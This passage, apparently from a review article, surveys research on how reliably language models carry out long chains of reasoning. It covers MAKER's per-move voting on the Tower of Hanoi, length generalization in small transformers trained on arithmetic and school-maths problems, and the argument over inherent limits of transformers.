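| 99% | 1 in a million | 34% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 in 730 | 0% | 8 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and got all 1,048,575 moves right.

Voting on each move takes much less computation than voting on longer stretches, because two long answers rarely agree in every detail. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply. This helps explain why Llama-3.1-405B gained only ten points from voting in Sun and colleagues' test, where the votes compared complete traces.

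The method only works if the right reply is the most common one at every step. If a model usually gave the same wrong answer at some step, that answer would win the vote. Errors also have to be mostly independent. In two runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, but the full run had more repeated errors than chance predicts. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the repeated errors. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

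The error rate on single moves hardly changed as the towers grew. In a single long answer, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier on taller towers. One difference is that MAKER gives the model only what it needs for the next move, an approach Pushkin and Abbé call atomic decomposition. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Their results were mixed, so isolating the steps isn't always enough.

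MAKER shows that a system built on a language model need not fail at long chains. It doesn't show that the model can plan, because the prompt supplies the method and a program keeps track of the moves. It also doesn't contradict the proofs. With an error rate of one in a billion per move, accuracy would still fall to one half after about 700 million moves.

### Models that solve longer problems than they saw

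Several small networks trained from scratch solve some problems longer than their training examples, which they shouldn't be able to do if models could only match patterns from training.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters on generated school maths problems. Each problem defines quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, in terms of each other, and its sentences are shuffled. The solutions in the training data list the necessary steps in order. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), so the numbers stay below 23 and the model can easily memorise each individual operation.

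One version trained on problems of up to 21 operations:

| Operations | Accuracy | Implied error rate per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (longest in training) | 99.4% | 0.03% |
| 28 | 94.4% | 0.21% |
| 30 | 90.6% | 0.33% |
| 32 | 82.8% | 0.59% |

The model could not have memorised the solutions. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion different solution structures, even ignoring the numbers and names, and no structure appeared in both the training and test data. Ye and colleagues kept the longer problems about as long in tokens as the training problems, so only the number of steps was unfamiliar, whereas Dziri and colleagues' tests changed both the token length and the number of steps. The model almost never computed a quantity that the answer didn't need, so it wasn't just working out everything in the problem.

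The training length still mattered. If the error rate per operation had stayed the same as at 21 operations, the model would have scored 99.1% at 32, but the rate at 32 was about 20 times higher. This partly supports both sides. The model had learned a method that works on new structures, but it applied the method less reliably to problems longer than those it was trained on.

When transformers struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers, it is usually because they lose track of which digits belong together. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) showed that labelling digits by their place value lets a model add much longer numbers than it trained on, but the same change helped much less with multiplication. Gallagher (2024), in a summary of *Faith and Fate* for the research lab Answer.AI, asked why such a specific fix would work on addition if subgraph matching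 were a general limit of transformers, and why it would not also work on multiplication.

A few months later, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) extended multiplication to longer numbers too, in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. They combined place-value labels with a scratchpad that lists the rows of the multiplication and then adds them one at a time, starting from the last digit, so each new digit depends on only a few earlier ones. A model trained on factors of up to 10 digits got at least 78.6% of products right when one factor had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15. On addition, a two-layer model trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits scored at least 90% when adding 30 numbers of 30 digits, which requires writing 1,023 tokens without a mistake. With the scratchpad but ordinary position labels, models already failed at 13 numbers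 of 13 digits.

Other combinations of written steps and position methods have also worked. A model in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) added 100-digit numbers, well beyond its training length, with 98% accuracy. *Position Coupling* (2024) extended multiplication from 40 digits to 90 when the other factor had a fixed length. All these designs require people to know the task's structure. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs relies on intuition and doesn't yet cover tasks whose structure is unknown.

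Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained an ordinary transformer with 14 million parameters in rounds. In each round, the model answered problems slightly harder than those it had been trained on, and its answers became training data for the next round. Starting from correct examples of up to 16 digits, it learned to add 100-digit numbers written in reverse. It also progressed from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 digit multiplication, using written steps, and from finding maze paths of 9 moves to paths of 30.

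This only works because a trained model can already solve problems slightly beyond its training range. Errors accumulate from round to round, and without filtering the model reached only 13.7% on 6 × 6-digit products after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed, which raised the accuracy of the 5 × 6 training answers from 31% to 93.3%. They also discarded unusually short answers, which often had missing steps. With both filters, accuracy on 6 × 6 products was nearly perfect. The final models had trained on long problems, so their scores don't measure how far beyond its training range a model can go in a single step, but they do show that the collapse in accuracy outside that range is not permanent.

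Some models do learn shortcuts that fail immediately on unfamiliar problems. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two-layer models learned to decide which points in a random network of 20 points are connected. Their accuracy was almost perfect on new random networks, but close to zero on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten in which every point is linked to every other. In the fully linked groups, all connected points are direct neighbours, so neither depth nor size can explain the failure. Adding layers didn't help. The paper concludes that transformers can learn the correct algorithm, but only from the right training data.

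### What the claim of an inherent limit still supports

Dziri and colleagues claimed that transformers may be inherently limited on complex multi-step problems "out-of-the-box", meaning without added planning or correction. They recommended adding planning modules and methods that refine a model's answers, and MAKER's voting is one such correction method. They also noted that transformers can, in principle, express solutions to all three of their tasks. Their experiments therefore support a limit on what the models had learned, rather than on what transformers can compute.

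Answers without written steps do have a limit of the second kind, because the network has a fixed number of layers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) connects this limit to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that some problems a computer can solve quickly in sequence have no fast parallel solution. If so, no network of fixed depth and practical size can solve every case of these problems in one pass. One example is simulating certain cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update step by step. The limit applies only to the hardest cases, as many individual problems have shortcuts, and written reasoning removes it.

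The argument about accumulating error still holds within a single answer from current models that write out their reasoning. As long as some errors go uncorrected, accuracy has to fall at some length, and recent tests still find lengths where it does. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 13% of grids right after 64 changes, and GPT-5.5 scored 67% on ProLong's proofs at depth 20. Neither result shows that the models were matching patterns. A test that could show this would have to keep the number of steps constant and change only how familiar they are.
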